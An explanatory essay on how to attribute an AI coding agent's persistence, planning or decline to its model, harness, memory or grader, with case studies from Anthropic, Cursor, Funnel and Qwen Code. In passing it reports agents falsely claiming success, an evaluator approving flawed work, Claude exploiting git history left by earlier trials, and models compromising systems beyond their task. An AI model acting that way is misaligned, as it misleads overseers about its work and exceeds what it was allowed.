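# How to tell whether an AI agent's behavior comes from its model, its harness or its memory

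## The parts of an agent and what it means to call one the cause

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task over many steps, reading files, running commands or searching the web, and using each result to choose the next step. The model is a trained network with fixed weights (the numbers set during training), and it only takes in text and returns text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that supplies instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model requests and feeds the results back. Many writers call the harness a scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses for programming. Some agents also have a memory, meaning information stored in one session and supplied to the agent in a later one.

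In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness. They point out that the model alone does not determine which actions are allowed, where long-term information is stored or how the system recovers from a failure. So when an agent starts finishing longer jobs or giving up early, the cause could lie in the model or elsewhere in the system. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe agent developers who see a benchmark score move by a few points and have no idea why.

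### One turn of a coding agent

Suppose a programmer asks Codex to fix a failing test in a date parser. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), who works on Codex at OpenAI, describes what happens next.

1. The harness assembles a prompt: its standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of what commands may touch, any instructions the user keeps on file, the working directory and finally the request. OpenAI's server arranges these into the text that the model receives, and adds a system message whose content the server controls.
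2. The model returns either a closing message or a request for a tool, for instance to run the test suite.
3. The harness runs the command and appends the output, here an error trace, to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the whole lengthened prompt back. Codex keeps every request stateless, so the model has nothing from the earlier steps except what the harness sends again. It may now request to open the parser, change a line and rerun the test.
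5. The loop repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request in it. Codex treats that message as the end of the turn.

The full record of these steps is the agent's trajectory. It can outgrow the context window, the most text the model can take in at one call, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. If the shorter version omits that a fix has already failed, the model may well try it again, and an observer may attribute that to bad planning.

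In this loop the model decides when the work is finished, and it can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the transcript from the outcome. For example, an agent can end by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

Other harnesses assign these decisions differently. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents on 12 dimensions in three layers: control of the loop, the interface to tools and environment, and the management of context, stored state and models. Rombaut considers who drives the loop arguably the most fundamental dimension. In nine of the 13 agents, the model picks the tools and directs the exploration. In Aider, the user picks the files and the model has no tools. After each edit, the harness runs the linter and the tests, and if either fails, it prompts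 the model again, up to a fixed number of times. Agentless runs a fixed pipeline that by default generates 20 candidate patches and picks one by majority vote. Mini-swe-agent, one of the simplest, gives the model one tool, a command line, and crashes if the history overflows the context window.

"It kept trying until the test passed" therefore describes a retry loop in Aider but mostly the model's choices in mini-swe-agent. "It gave up" could describe a crash. Rombaut did not measure performance, so his taxonomy shows where decisions are made but does not rank them by importance. It also leaves out closed products such as Claude Code.

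*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) turns the same observation into a three-level scale. At the lowest level, the harness performs every critical step, and differences between models disappear from the scores. At the middle level, the model makes one decision, whether to retry or skip after a fault. At the highest level, the model handles everything, including copying out the final records, so the score mixes a weak model's clerical failures with its bad decisions. The paper argues that nobody can interpret a score without knowing its level, which seems right to me, particularly for claims about persistence.

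### Where a change can enter

Nine places can alter what the programmer sees.

| Place | What it settles in the failing-test task | A change that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which action the model proposes for a given prompt | The harness sends some steps to a different model |
| Serving software | How the provider runs the model and lays out its prompt | The provider edits its own system message |
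| Reasoning effort | How much the model works through before it acts | The same label buys a different amount |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as "run the tests before finishing" | The instructions change along with the model |
| Tools | Which actions exist and what they return | An outside tool server alters its list mid-session |
| Context management | How much of the history the model still receives | Summarizing starts earlier |
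| Stored memory | What arrives from earlier sessions | A background process adds entries |
| Environment | The code, the installed software, the machine | Files remain from an earlier attempt |
| Grader | What counts as fixed | The tolerance for rounding changes |

Several of these change together. Codex ships instructions written for particular models, so a user who switches the model also switches the instructions, unless a setting overrides them. An agent may also use more than one model. Rombaut found that Codex routes work to four, one of which scores the risk of tool calls and two of which extract memories. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) requested "high" effort in every harness it compared and warned that the label may not mean the same thinking budget in each.

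*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness more finely, into eight components, and separates the sandbox (what a command can reach) from the permission rules (what the agent may do without asking). It places the weights and the target environment outside the harness. The grader is not part of the agent, but it still affects the score. In tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two harnesses gave the agent a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component for its own copy, and the grader then crashed. The results table would have shown these trials as failures by the agent.

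### Session history and memory

The prompt that grows during the date-parser job is session history, which disappears when the session ends unless something saves part of it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week. Without memory, it relearns the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A memory store outside the model would hold those facts, and the agent would write to it, tidy it and read from it.

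Du also counts the contents of the context window as memory, calling them working memory. Attributing behavior requires separating these contents from the memory store because they need different tests. One test empties the store and the other shortens the current session's history, and changing one doesn't change the other.

Some cases are hard to classify as memory. A summary that the harness makes partway through a session is context management, since it never leaves the session. An instruction file that a user wrote by hand persists for months, but Rombaut does not count it as memory because the agent never writes to it. Of the 13 agents he examined, five keep nothing of their own between sessions, while Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write its own standing rules. The environment can also act as unintended memory. On some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage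 by reading the git history (the log of code changes) left by previous trials.

### Cause as a contrast

To call a part the cause is to make a claim about something that did not happen: what the agent would have done had only this part been different. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the standard statistical form. Take a unit *u*, a treatment *t*, an alternative *c* and an outcome *Y*. The effect of *t* on *u*, relative to *c*, is

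$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

Here *u* could be one attempt at the date parser, *t* the new harness, *c* the old one, and *Y* equal to 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. The new harness has an effect only relative to some alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes similar accounts, on which a causal claim has the form "c rather than c* causes e", and a fuller version that also names the alternative outcome. In the fuller version, "the planning tool did it" becomes "the planning tool, rather than no planning tool, made the agent finish rather than stop at the first error". If the alternative is a plain to-do file instead of no planning tool, the claim may be false.

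Holland's "fundamental problem" is that nobody can observe the same unit's outcome under both treatment and control. A pupil who spends a year on one arithmetic course cannot spend that same year on another. Flicking a light switch and watching the light seems to avoid the problem, but only if the light was not already flickering by itself. An engineer can restore an agent's files and run it again, but the model samples its output, so two attempts can differ even when nobody has changed anything. Researchers can instead estimate the average effect over many units, $E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$, which for agents means using many tasks and repeated attempts. This average does not show what caused a particular outcome, so a harness that solves five more tasks in a hundred may have had nothing to do with any one success.

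The simple contrast also has a known weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), forty years of discussion have cast doubt on any simple analysis of single causes along these lines. One problem is that one cause can back up another. Suppose the model habitually reruns the tests before it finishes, and the harness would have run them anyway. Removing either check alone changes nothing, so each looks useless when tested separately, even though failures get through when both are removed.

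Three terms for such comparisons recur in the research.

An *ablation* removes or disables one component and keeps the rest fixed, to find out what that component does. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, built a small harness for ablations, in which they can switch off summarizing, planning or direct access to tools, one at a time. They warn that some mechanisms operate only under particular conditions. For example, switching off the summarizer tests nothing if the history never fills the context window.

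A *confound* is something that changed together with the suspected cause and could explain the result instead. A runner who buys new shoes and moves to a flatter route in the same week can't tell whether the shoes made her faster. Rombaut found a confound in published research on coding agents. One study compared trajectories from the OpenHands harness running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with trajectories from Prometheus running DeepSeek-V3, so any difference could have come from the harness or the model.

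An *interaction* exists when the effect of one part depends on which other part it is combined with. Left-handed scissors help a left-handed person and hinder a right-handed one, so whether they are better than other scissors depends on who uses them. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses and found that no harness was best across models and tasks. Interactions also affect how credit for a result can be divided among the parts.

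### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model may be able to find the bug in the date parser and still stop before looking for it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call the first kind of property a capability and the second a propensity, and they give the two different mathematics. For a capability, the chance of success is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

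where θ is the model's level, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* the steepness of the curve and σ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More capability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

with *A* scaling the peak to 1. Success is now likely only between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, 30 dollars with a 50% chance and 500 dollars with a 1% chance. The middle option is worth most on average (15 dollars, against 10 and 5), and both a reckless and an overcautious chooser miss it. Persistence plausibly has the same shape, since an agent that stops at the first error fails and so does one that spends its whole budget on a dead end.

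The test covered six families of models and used multiple-choice questions easy enough that the models would not fail for lack of ability. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on other tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted behavior better than either alone. Multiple-choice questions are very different from a coding session, so I would apply the distinction between propensity and capability to agents, but not the numbers.

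A model's propensities also depend on its setup. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which builds on the same method, uses only system prompts to shift a model along its scale from −3 to +3, and in an agent the harness supplies the system prompt. Gertler and colleagues cite a starker example from OpenAI, which measured how readily its models compromise computer systems outside the scope of their task. In preliminary experiments, that tendency could be more than 100 times lower under a production harness and system prompt than in the research setup. The figure comes from one evaluation, and the harness and prompt changed together, but it shows that such a tendency can't be determined from the weights alone. Similarly, Starace (2026) argues in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that published capability scores mix what a model can do with what its harness lets it do.

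### "The agent improved" and "the model improved"

Saying that an agent improved is different from saying that its new model caused the improvement. The first claim is about a whole configuration, meaning one model in one harness with fixed settings and memory. It can be tested by running the old and new configurations on the same tasks with the same grader, even if several parts differ between them. Testing the second claim requires running the old and new models in the same harness, with the same settings and stored memory. A model's effect can depend on the harness, so the claim should name the harness unless the models have been compared in more than one. According to *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a claim that credits a component should also state what the component changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses. An agent that solves more tasks because its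 budget doubled has improved in a sense, but few people would call that better planning.

An agent's score can change a lot while its model stays the same. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With those problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. The model had not improved, and we can't tell how much the agent had, because the harness and the grading changed together and Anthropic published no score for either change alone.

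<!-- Two corrections to the text above. In "One turn of a coding agent", the last sentence should end: "…without knowing its level, and that applies with particular force to claims about persistence." In "What a model can do and what it tends to do", the sentence on multiple-choice questions should end: "…so the distinction carries over to agents more safely than the numbers do." -->

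## Turning a claim about persistence or planning into a test

Developers who build agents for long jobs often credit one feature of the harness with keeping the agent at work. They may say that a loop made it persistent or that a to-do list got it to plan. Most of these accounts describe one large project, and few include a second run without the feature.

### What developers have claimed

The simplest such feature is a restart loop. The best-known one, Ralph, is one line of shell script that restarts a coding agent on the same prompt file every time the agent exits. Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, traces it to the programmer Geoff Huntley. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes running 16 agents at Anthropic in a similar loop. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build the Linux kernel,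 for just under $20,000.

Carlini built the loop because Claude Code eventually stops during a long task and waits for a person. He reports no attempt to build the compiler without the loop, so we don't know how far Claude would have got in one long session, or with a person typing "continue" whenever it stopped. Of the earlier models he tried, Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. This suggests that the model made the difference, but Carlini also improved the harness as he went. For example, when all 16 agents got stuck on the same kernel bugs, he added a way to check their work against GCC, an established compiler. He does not say whether the earlier models had the same help.

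Other developers credit written plans. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes agents that saw earlier sessions' progress on a half-built app and declared the job done. To fix this, the agent in the first session now writes a list of features, over 200 for a clone of the claude.ai website, and marks them all as failing. The fix also included a progress file and a first git commit, so testing whether the list made the difference would require a run with those two but without the list.

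In a post on how the Claude Code team designs tools, Anthropic says that the first models needed a to-do list to stay on track and still forgot their goal, so the harness reminded them every five turns. Later models treated the reminders as instructions to stick to the list, even when they should have changed course. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code supplies the to-do tools by default only to Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer ones keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Both accounts are based on the team's judgment and include no rates.

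Cursor, which makes a code editor, credits its agents' long runs to a division of labor. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a system of hundreds of agents. Planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge decides after each cycle whether to continue. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. According to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, the project began with a single agent on Opus 4.5, which lost track of the work and often reported success when it was far from finished. The team then switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and later built a new harness for many agents.

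Cursor's explanations of the result differ. It told Fortune (2026) that models had become smarter and that a custom layer kept the agents from descending into chaos. Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* says the agent stays on track because several agents check each other's work against the plan. Lin ranks the prompts above both the harness and the models. He also found that Opus 4.5 tends to stop earlier than GPT-5.2, but he gives no counts and does not say whether the two ran in the same harness. Ranking prompts, harness and models would need runs that change one at a time, such as the old model in the new harness.

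An Anthropic engineer gave Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a retro game maker and had it build the app twice, once alone and once in a harness with a planner, a generator that wrote the code and an evaluator that clicked through the running app. The game in the version built alone did not respond to input. The harness version was playable but cost over 20 times as much. Each setup was run only once, and the planner had also expanded the request into a 16-feature specification. A fairer comparison would give a single agent the same specification and budget.

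The engineer then removed parts one at a time. Without the planner, the generator built a less ambitious app. He also stopped dividing the work into short sprints, and the generator still ran coherently for over two hours. But by then the model was Opus 4.6 and the app was a music program, so the result does not show whether Opus 4.5 needed the sprints.

### Four explanations for the same long run

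If an agent works for a week, the harness could be responsible in two ways. It may *enforce* the behavior by keeping the job going whatever the model does. Ralph Loop, an official Anthropic plugin, intercepts the model's attempt to exit and feeds it the prompt again until the model prints an agreed phrase or reaches a set number of rounds. Or the harness may *elicit* the behavior with text that changes what the model does. Lin found that telling the agent to generate many tasks produced only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 made it noticeably more ambitious.

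Carlini's harness both prompts the model to keep working and forces it to. He writes that he built it to "elicit" sustained progress, and his prompt asks the model to break the problem into pieces, keep track of them and keep going until the result is perfect. But Carlini remarks that "Claude has no choice" about the last instruction, because the loop restarts the model regardless.

*Training* is another possible source, in which case the model would keep working in a plain harness too. The right way to test this is to change the model and keep the harness the same, and the best evidence among these accounts comes from such a comparison. Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its tasks early as it neared what it took to be its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness clear the context and start a fresh agent with written notes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when they ran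 the same harness with Opus 4.5, the early wrap-ups were gone and the resets had become "dead weight". The post gives no numbers.

The remaining possibility is *selection*, meaning that the case was one of many and people heard about it because it went well. Dex is unusually open about the others. Along with the programming language that Huntley's loop built, he lists a productivity app whose output "sucked" and a six-hour refactoring that his team liked but never merged. For illustration, suppose a configuration finishes a week-long project one time in ten, and 20 developers each try it once. The chance that at least one of them has a success to write about is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

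These explanations predict different things when someone removes the feature or changes the model.

| Explanation | Remove the feature, keep the model | Change the model, keep the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Jobs end at the model's first stop, and the model stops as often as before | Jobs still run long, even with a model that stops often |
| Elicitation | The model itself stops sooner or plans less | The effect may grow, shrink or reverse, because models respond differently to the same text |
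| Training | Little changes | The behavior changes although the harness has not |
| Selection | Fresh tasks rarely show the behavior, with or without the feature | Fresh tasks rarely show it with either model |

More than one row can apply at once. A to-do list may work only with a model that has learned to follow lists, and removing either the list or that learned habit would then end the behavior. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found such interactions between models and whole harnesses on a public leaderboard of agents, but their data were too coarse to isolate the effects of single components.

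Plans that the agent writes for itself are harder to attribute. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats the things an agent makes while it works, such as tests and temporary tools, as separate from both the model's abilities and the harness its developers supply. When Carlini's agents got stuck on a bug, they often kept a running document of failed approaches. The model wrote that document, but its prompt included an instruction to track its work. Deleting that instruction and checking whether the document still appears would show whether the behavior came from the prompt or from the model's training.

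In Claude Code, as in Codex, changing the model can also change the instructions. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that each model now has its own system prompt, and that only the newest models get a version that is 80% shorter. The to-do tools also depend on the model, so a user who moves from Opus 4.7 to a newer model may lose them at the same time. A setting turns these tools back on, so a tester can run a newer model with and without them.

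### What "emergent" adds

Lin observes that Cursor's final design resembles the way some software teams work, and suggests that this may be emergent behavior because nobody explicitly trained the models to work like that.

But Cursor's engineers designed that structure. They arrived at planners, subplanners and workers after three earlier arrangements of agents had run into trouble. In one, the agents had equal roles and a shared file and could organize themselves, but they held locks on the file for too long and avoided the large tasks. The roles came from the harness, though the agents may have been surprisingly good at filling them, and a planner did decide for itself when to create a subplanner.

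Calling a behavior "emergent" means at most that nobody wrote it into the harness or trained the model to do it. Anyone with the prompts and source code can check the claim about the harness. Outsiders usually can't check the claim about training, and that includes Cursor, which did not train the OpenAI models it used. Even if both claims are true, they don't identify the cause, because an unplanned behavior can still depend entirely on a loop or a tool.

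Huntley calls leaving a Ralph loop on too long "overbaking", and Dex describes the result as bizarre emergent behavior, such as support for post-quantum cryptography that nobody had requested. A more ordinary explanation is that the loop kept prompting the agent after the useful work had run out. If so, the agent should not make these additions when the loop stops as soon as the requested features pass their tests.

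### Behaviors that can be counted

"Persistent" and "able to plan" are too vague to test until someone says what to count in the trajectories. Four measures cover most of the claims above.

A **voluntary stop on unfinished work** occurs when the model returns a message with no tool request while an outside check shows that work remains. Crashes, exhausted budgets and questions that only the user can answer do not count. Evaluators can often use logs to tell these cases apart. For example, in Anthropic's agent software, a session that reaches its turn limit ends with a distinct result code. The rate of voluntary stops should be per session, because a restart loop turns one job into many sessions.

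It is worth recording what the model claimed when it stopped. Users of Claude Code complain when it reports finishing two parts out of five and asks whether to continue, and Wu told Willison that the team is building tests for such habits. That report is at least true, unlike the false announcements of success in Lin's first attempts. Something other than the agent also has to check the work. Anthropic's engineer found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work. Even the separate evaluator, before he tuned it, would find a real problem and justify approving the result anyway.

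**Runs ending without an edit** are those that leave every file unchanged on tasks that require a code change. Their share of all runs on those tasks is easy to compute and needs no judge. It doesn't distinguish an agent that quit immediately from one that read files until its budget ran out, so the number of steps should be reported beside it.

After a failed action, the next attempt is new if the agent has changed the action or something the action depends on, and repetition if it has changed neither. Rerunning a test after editing the code is therefore a new attempt, even though the command is identical. Waiting for a slow job is an exception, since an agent may have good reason to check its status ten times.

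**Plan adherence** is the share of planned steps that the agent either carries out or explicitly revises. Revisions have to count, or agents will score higher for rigidly following an outdated list, as the Claude Code team saw models do because of its reminders. Adherence also doesn't measure whether the plan was good. For example, Lin's agents followed a vague instruction to implement web specifications and ended up working on obscure features that hardly anyone uses.

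A comparison of planning across models needs a sign of planning that every model can show, such as whether the agent completes dependent steps in a workable order. Counting entries in the to-do tool would be misleading, because Claude Code no longer gives that tool to Anthropic's newest models by default. Their counts would drop even if they planned as much as before.

### One query, 254 times

Developers most readily report how many hours an agent worked and how many tool calls it made, but both figures can be high when the agent is making no progress. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) describes a test at the company Funnel, whose internal agent answers questions from business data. The harness randomly assigned each new task to either GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, or Claude Opus 4.8.

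GLM was faster per model call, at 7.8 seconds against 18.1, but it made 66% more tool calls, averaging 19 per task against 11, and took 14% longer to complete its tasks. It executed the same database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another, even though every call succeeded. In one case, the model repeatedly tried to get more data from a tool that only ever showed a 20-row preview.

This agent looks extremely persistent when measured by running time or number of actions, and it would also score well on voluntary stops because it made none. A measure of what the agent does after a failure would miss the problem too, because no call had failed. Repetition therefore has to be counted over all calls. If the database did not change in the meantime, 253 of the 254 calls were repeats that could not have given the model new information. An agent is persistent toward a goal only if its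 further actions, such as requesting the next 20 rows or looking for another tool, could bring it closer to that goal.

The random assignment supports putting some of the blame on the model, since GLM made more calls than Opus on comparable tasks within this harness. But Catovic puts much of the blame on the harness. The tool did not make clear that its output was a preview, nothing limited repeated calls, and some saved instructions referred to tables that did not exist. Opus got around most of these problems, which suggests that the harm done by an unclear tool depends on the model using it. Catovic says that GLM-5.2 later worked well but gives no figures from after the repairs. To test the explanation, Funnel could label the preview as a preview, change nothing else and count the repeated calls for both models again.

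### A restart loop in numbers

In this invented example, an agent attempts 100 programming tasks. It finishes 60, and on the other 40 the model stops early. The developers add a loop that restarts the model whenever the project's tests still fail. The model again stops early on 40 tasks in its first session, but after restarts it finishes 25 of them, so completion rises from 60% to 85%.

The developers can truthfully say that the loop made the agent complete more tasks, by 25 points. They can't say that it made the model more persistent, because the model's tendency to stop in its first session is the same 40% as before. Completion alone would not reveal this, since other changes could produce the same 85%:

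| Invented configuration | Early stops in the first session | Finished after a restart | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no loop | 40 | none | 60 |
| Original model, restart loop | 40 | 25 | 85 |
| Original model, prompt that says to finish every part | 15 | none | 85 |
| New model, no loop | 15 | none | 85 |

The loop makes the agent continue when the model tries to stop, the prompt gets the model to keep working, and the new model keeps working without either. The difference matters when someone moves the model to another harness. Without the loop, the original model goes back to 60%, while the new model may well keep its 85%. If the harness logs every stop, including those that the loop overrides, the developers can see when the loop kept the agent going.

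The result also depends on what ends the loop. Anthropic's plugin stops when the model prints the agreed phrase, even if the model mistakenly reports that it has finished. If 10 of the 25 rescued tasks had first stopped with a false claim of success, and the model had printed the phrase each time, the plugin would have missed them and completion would have been 75%, while a loop that checks the tests would have caught them.

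The 25-point gain also doesn't show why restarting helped. Dex argues that Ralph was meant to divide the work into small pieces, each with a fresh context window, rather than to run forever. On that view, the model did better because its context no longer contained a long and confusing history. But it may just have benefited from another try. To find out, the developers could copy the files from the 40 stopped tasks and continue each task in three ways with the same extra budget: in the old session, in a fresh session with the files kept, and from scratch. If only the fresh session with the files completes about 25 of the tasks, Dex is probably right. If starting from scratch does as well, the agent needed a second attempt, and the loop was one way to provide it.

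## Reconstructing what changed when a deployed agent behaves differently

Daily users are often the first to notice that an agent has changed. By then the old configuration may be gone, and several parts of the agent may have changed in the same month, along with the users' own work. This happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Fortune reported in April that some users had canceled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response.

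### Three changes in seven weeks

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the quality complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not alter the models or affect developers who called them directly through Anthropic's API.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models | Where it entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Reasoning effort |
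| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Context management |
| Limit on the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | System prompt |

At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code's interface appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so the team made it the default and explained why in a dialog. The team knew about the loss from its tests but misjudged how much users would mind. People soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Most users stayed on medium even after the team made the setting easier to see, and on April 7 the team reversed the change.

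The deletion bug came from a change meant to save money and time. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the session history, where the model can later see why it made an edit. The team wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the code deleted it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. As Claude kept working, it had less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw it forget, repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

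Code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests missed the bug, which appeared only in resumed sessions. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The team took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and it credits users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. Resumed sessions are common in ordinary use. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 on his machine and estimated that he prompts more in such sessions than in recently started ones.

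The length limit was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the investigation, engineers ran ablations on single lines of the system prompt using a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not name that evaluation or give the number of tasks and runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop is chance. It also says the limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes, which would make the harm an interaction effect.

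InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a user who found the brevity instructions still in the prompt after the announced fix and wrote a script to counteract them. The script countered five habits at once, only one of which was brevity, so its success does not isolate the effect of the brevity instructions. InfoQ nevertheless treats that success as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis.

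The overlapping schedules made the decline look broad and inconsistent, but they also help to sort the complaints. Before March 26, only the change to the default effort level was in force, and it did not affect anyone who had set high effort by hand. Between April 10 and April 16, none of the three changes applied to an up-to-date copy of Claude Code, so a complaint from that week needs another explanation.

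### What session logs could show

By early April, Anthropic already had an outside audit. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Stella Laurenzo filed it on GitHub and Ben Vanik analyzed the data. Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which Claude wrote from his data, covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1.

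| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

A script can count all of these. Together they are strong evidence that the agent was behaving differently in these projects, but they don't show why. The dates don't align closely with Anthropic's three causes, although InfoQ writes that the symptoms do. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the next week, more than two weeks before the effort change. The deletion bug overlaps only with the last week of the audit, and the length limit came after it.

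The audit attributes the change to reduced thinking. Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning from the logs in early March, so Vanik estimated its length from the length of a signature attached to each reasoning block. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.971 in 7,146 blocks where he had both. The estimated median reasoning length fell from about 2,200 characters before February 9 to about 720 in late February. But nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the correlation still held once all the reasoning was hidden.

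Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that the hiding affects only the display. He pointed instead to the effort default, which he dates to March 3, and to the launch of Opus 4.6 with "adaptive thinking", in which the model sets how long it thinks. He dates the launch to February 9, the day after Vanik's baseline for thinking length ends. The audit does not separate sessions by model, so the model may have changed between its before and after periods, along with the way thinking length is set.

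Vanik's workload had changed too. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the worst one. The most quoted figure, an 80-fold rise in API requests, is doubtful. It is based on 1,498 requests in February and 119,341 in March. But the same table lists 5,608 user prompts for February, and a prompt normally takes at least one request, so February's logs are almost certainly incomplete.

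The audit also counts 173 times that a stop-hook script caught the model dodging responsibility or stopping early, all after March 8. But Vanik added each phrase to the script after an incident, and the report does not mention running the finished list over February's transcripts. The categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, so neither breakdown matches the total.

Comparing turns within sessions gave a better lead. According to Agent Hypervisor, Cherny examined five transcripts from a user who had already set high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made facts up, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. The model, harness and effort setting were the same throughout, so the default effort setting can't explain these errors. Anthropic's later account does not list adaptive thinking among its causes, so the February decline still has no confirmed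 explanation.

### One model in 35 harness releases

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's investigation, because Claude Code's source is closed and its models run on servers they don't control. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an open-source agent, Qwen Code, because they could control both its harness and its model. They tested 35 successive releases of the harness with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on their own server. They ran each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports in Python projects.

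The pass rate averaged 30.5% with no significant trend, peaking at 39% in some of the earliest releases. The agent's use of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) rose 71%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The likely reasons are an opening prompt about 8% longer and 18% more turns, each of which sends the whole history again. The model was the same in every release, though users often blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update.

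With 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in pass rate. When nothing changed between two runs, a task passed in one and failed in the other 12.3% of the time. At that rate, two identical releases would differ by seven points or more about one time in 20. The team's largest reported improvement between neighboring releases, from 27% to 34%, is exactly seven points. Since there were 34 steps between releases, a gain of that size could be due to chance. That release included a five-line change to the default sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its next token. The team suggests that this change may have helped, but nobody tested it by reverting those lines.

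Ben Sghaier and colleagues also correlated 22 features of each release with its results. The ratio of bug reports to feature requests correlated most strongly with a high pass rate (0.546), but bug reports plainly do not make an agent better. Releases differ in too many ways at once for such correlations to identify a cause.

Even the paper's closest case study doesn't isolate which code change raised token use. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks with 52% more tokens. (Elsewhere the paper gives 139% for this release, but 52% fits its token counts.) Two of the release's six code changes affected the agent's behavior. One rewrote the search tools, and the other reformatted what tools return. Running the release with each change removed in turn would show which one raised token use. The study also used a single model, and another might perform better or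 worse with longer prompts.

### Changes on the provider's side

The model may change even when the harness is frozen. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that providers update models under unchanged names. Kirgis and colleagues, in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), tested ChatGPT-5 in October on a benchmark of long conversations and compared the results with the benchmark's August results for the same model name. In August, harmful behaviors such as sycophancy had outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one, and by October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which suggests that the reversal came from a change in ChatGPT-5 rather than in the test.

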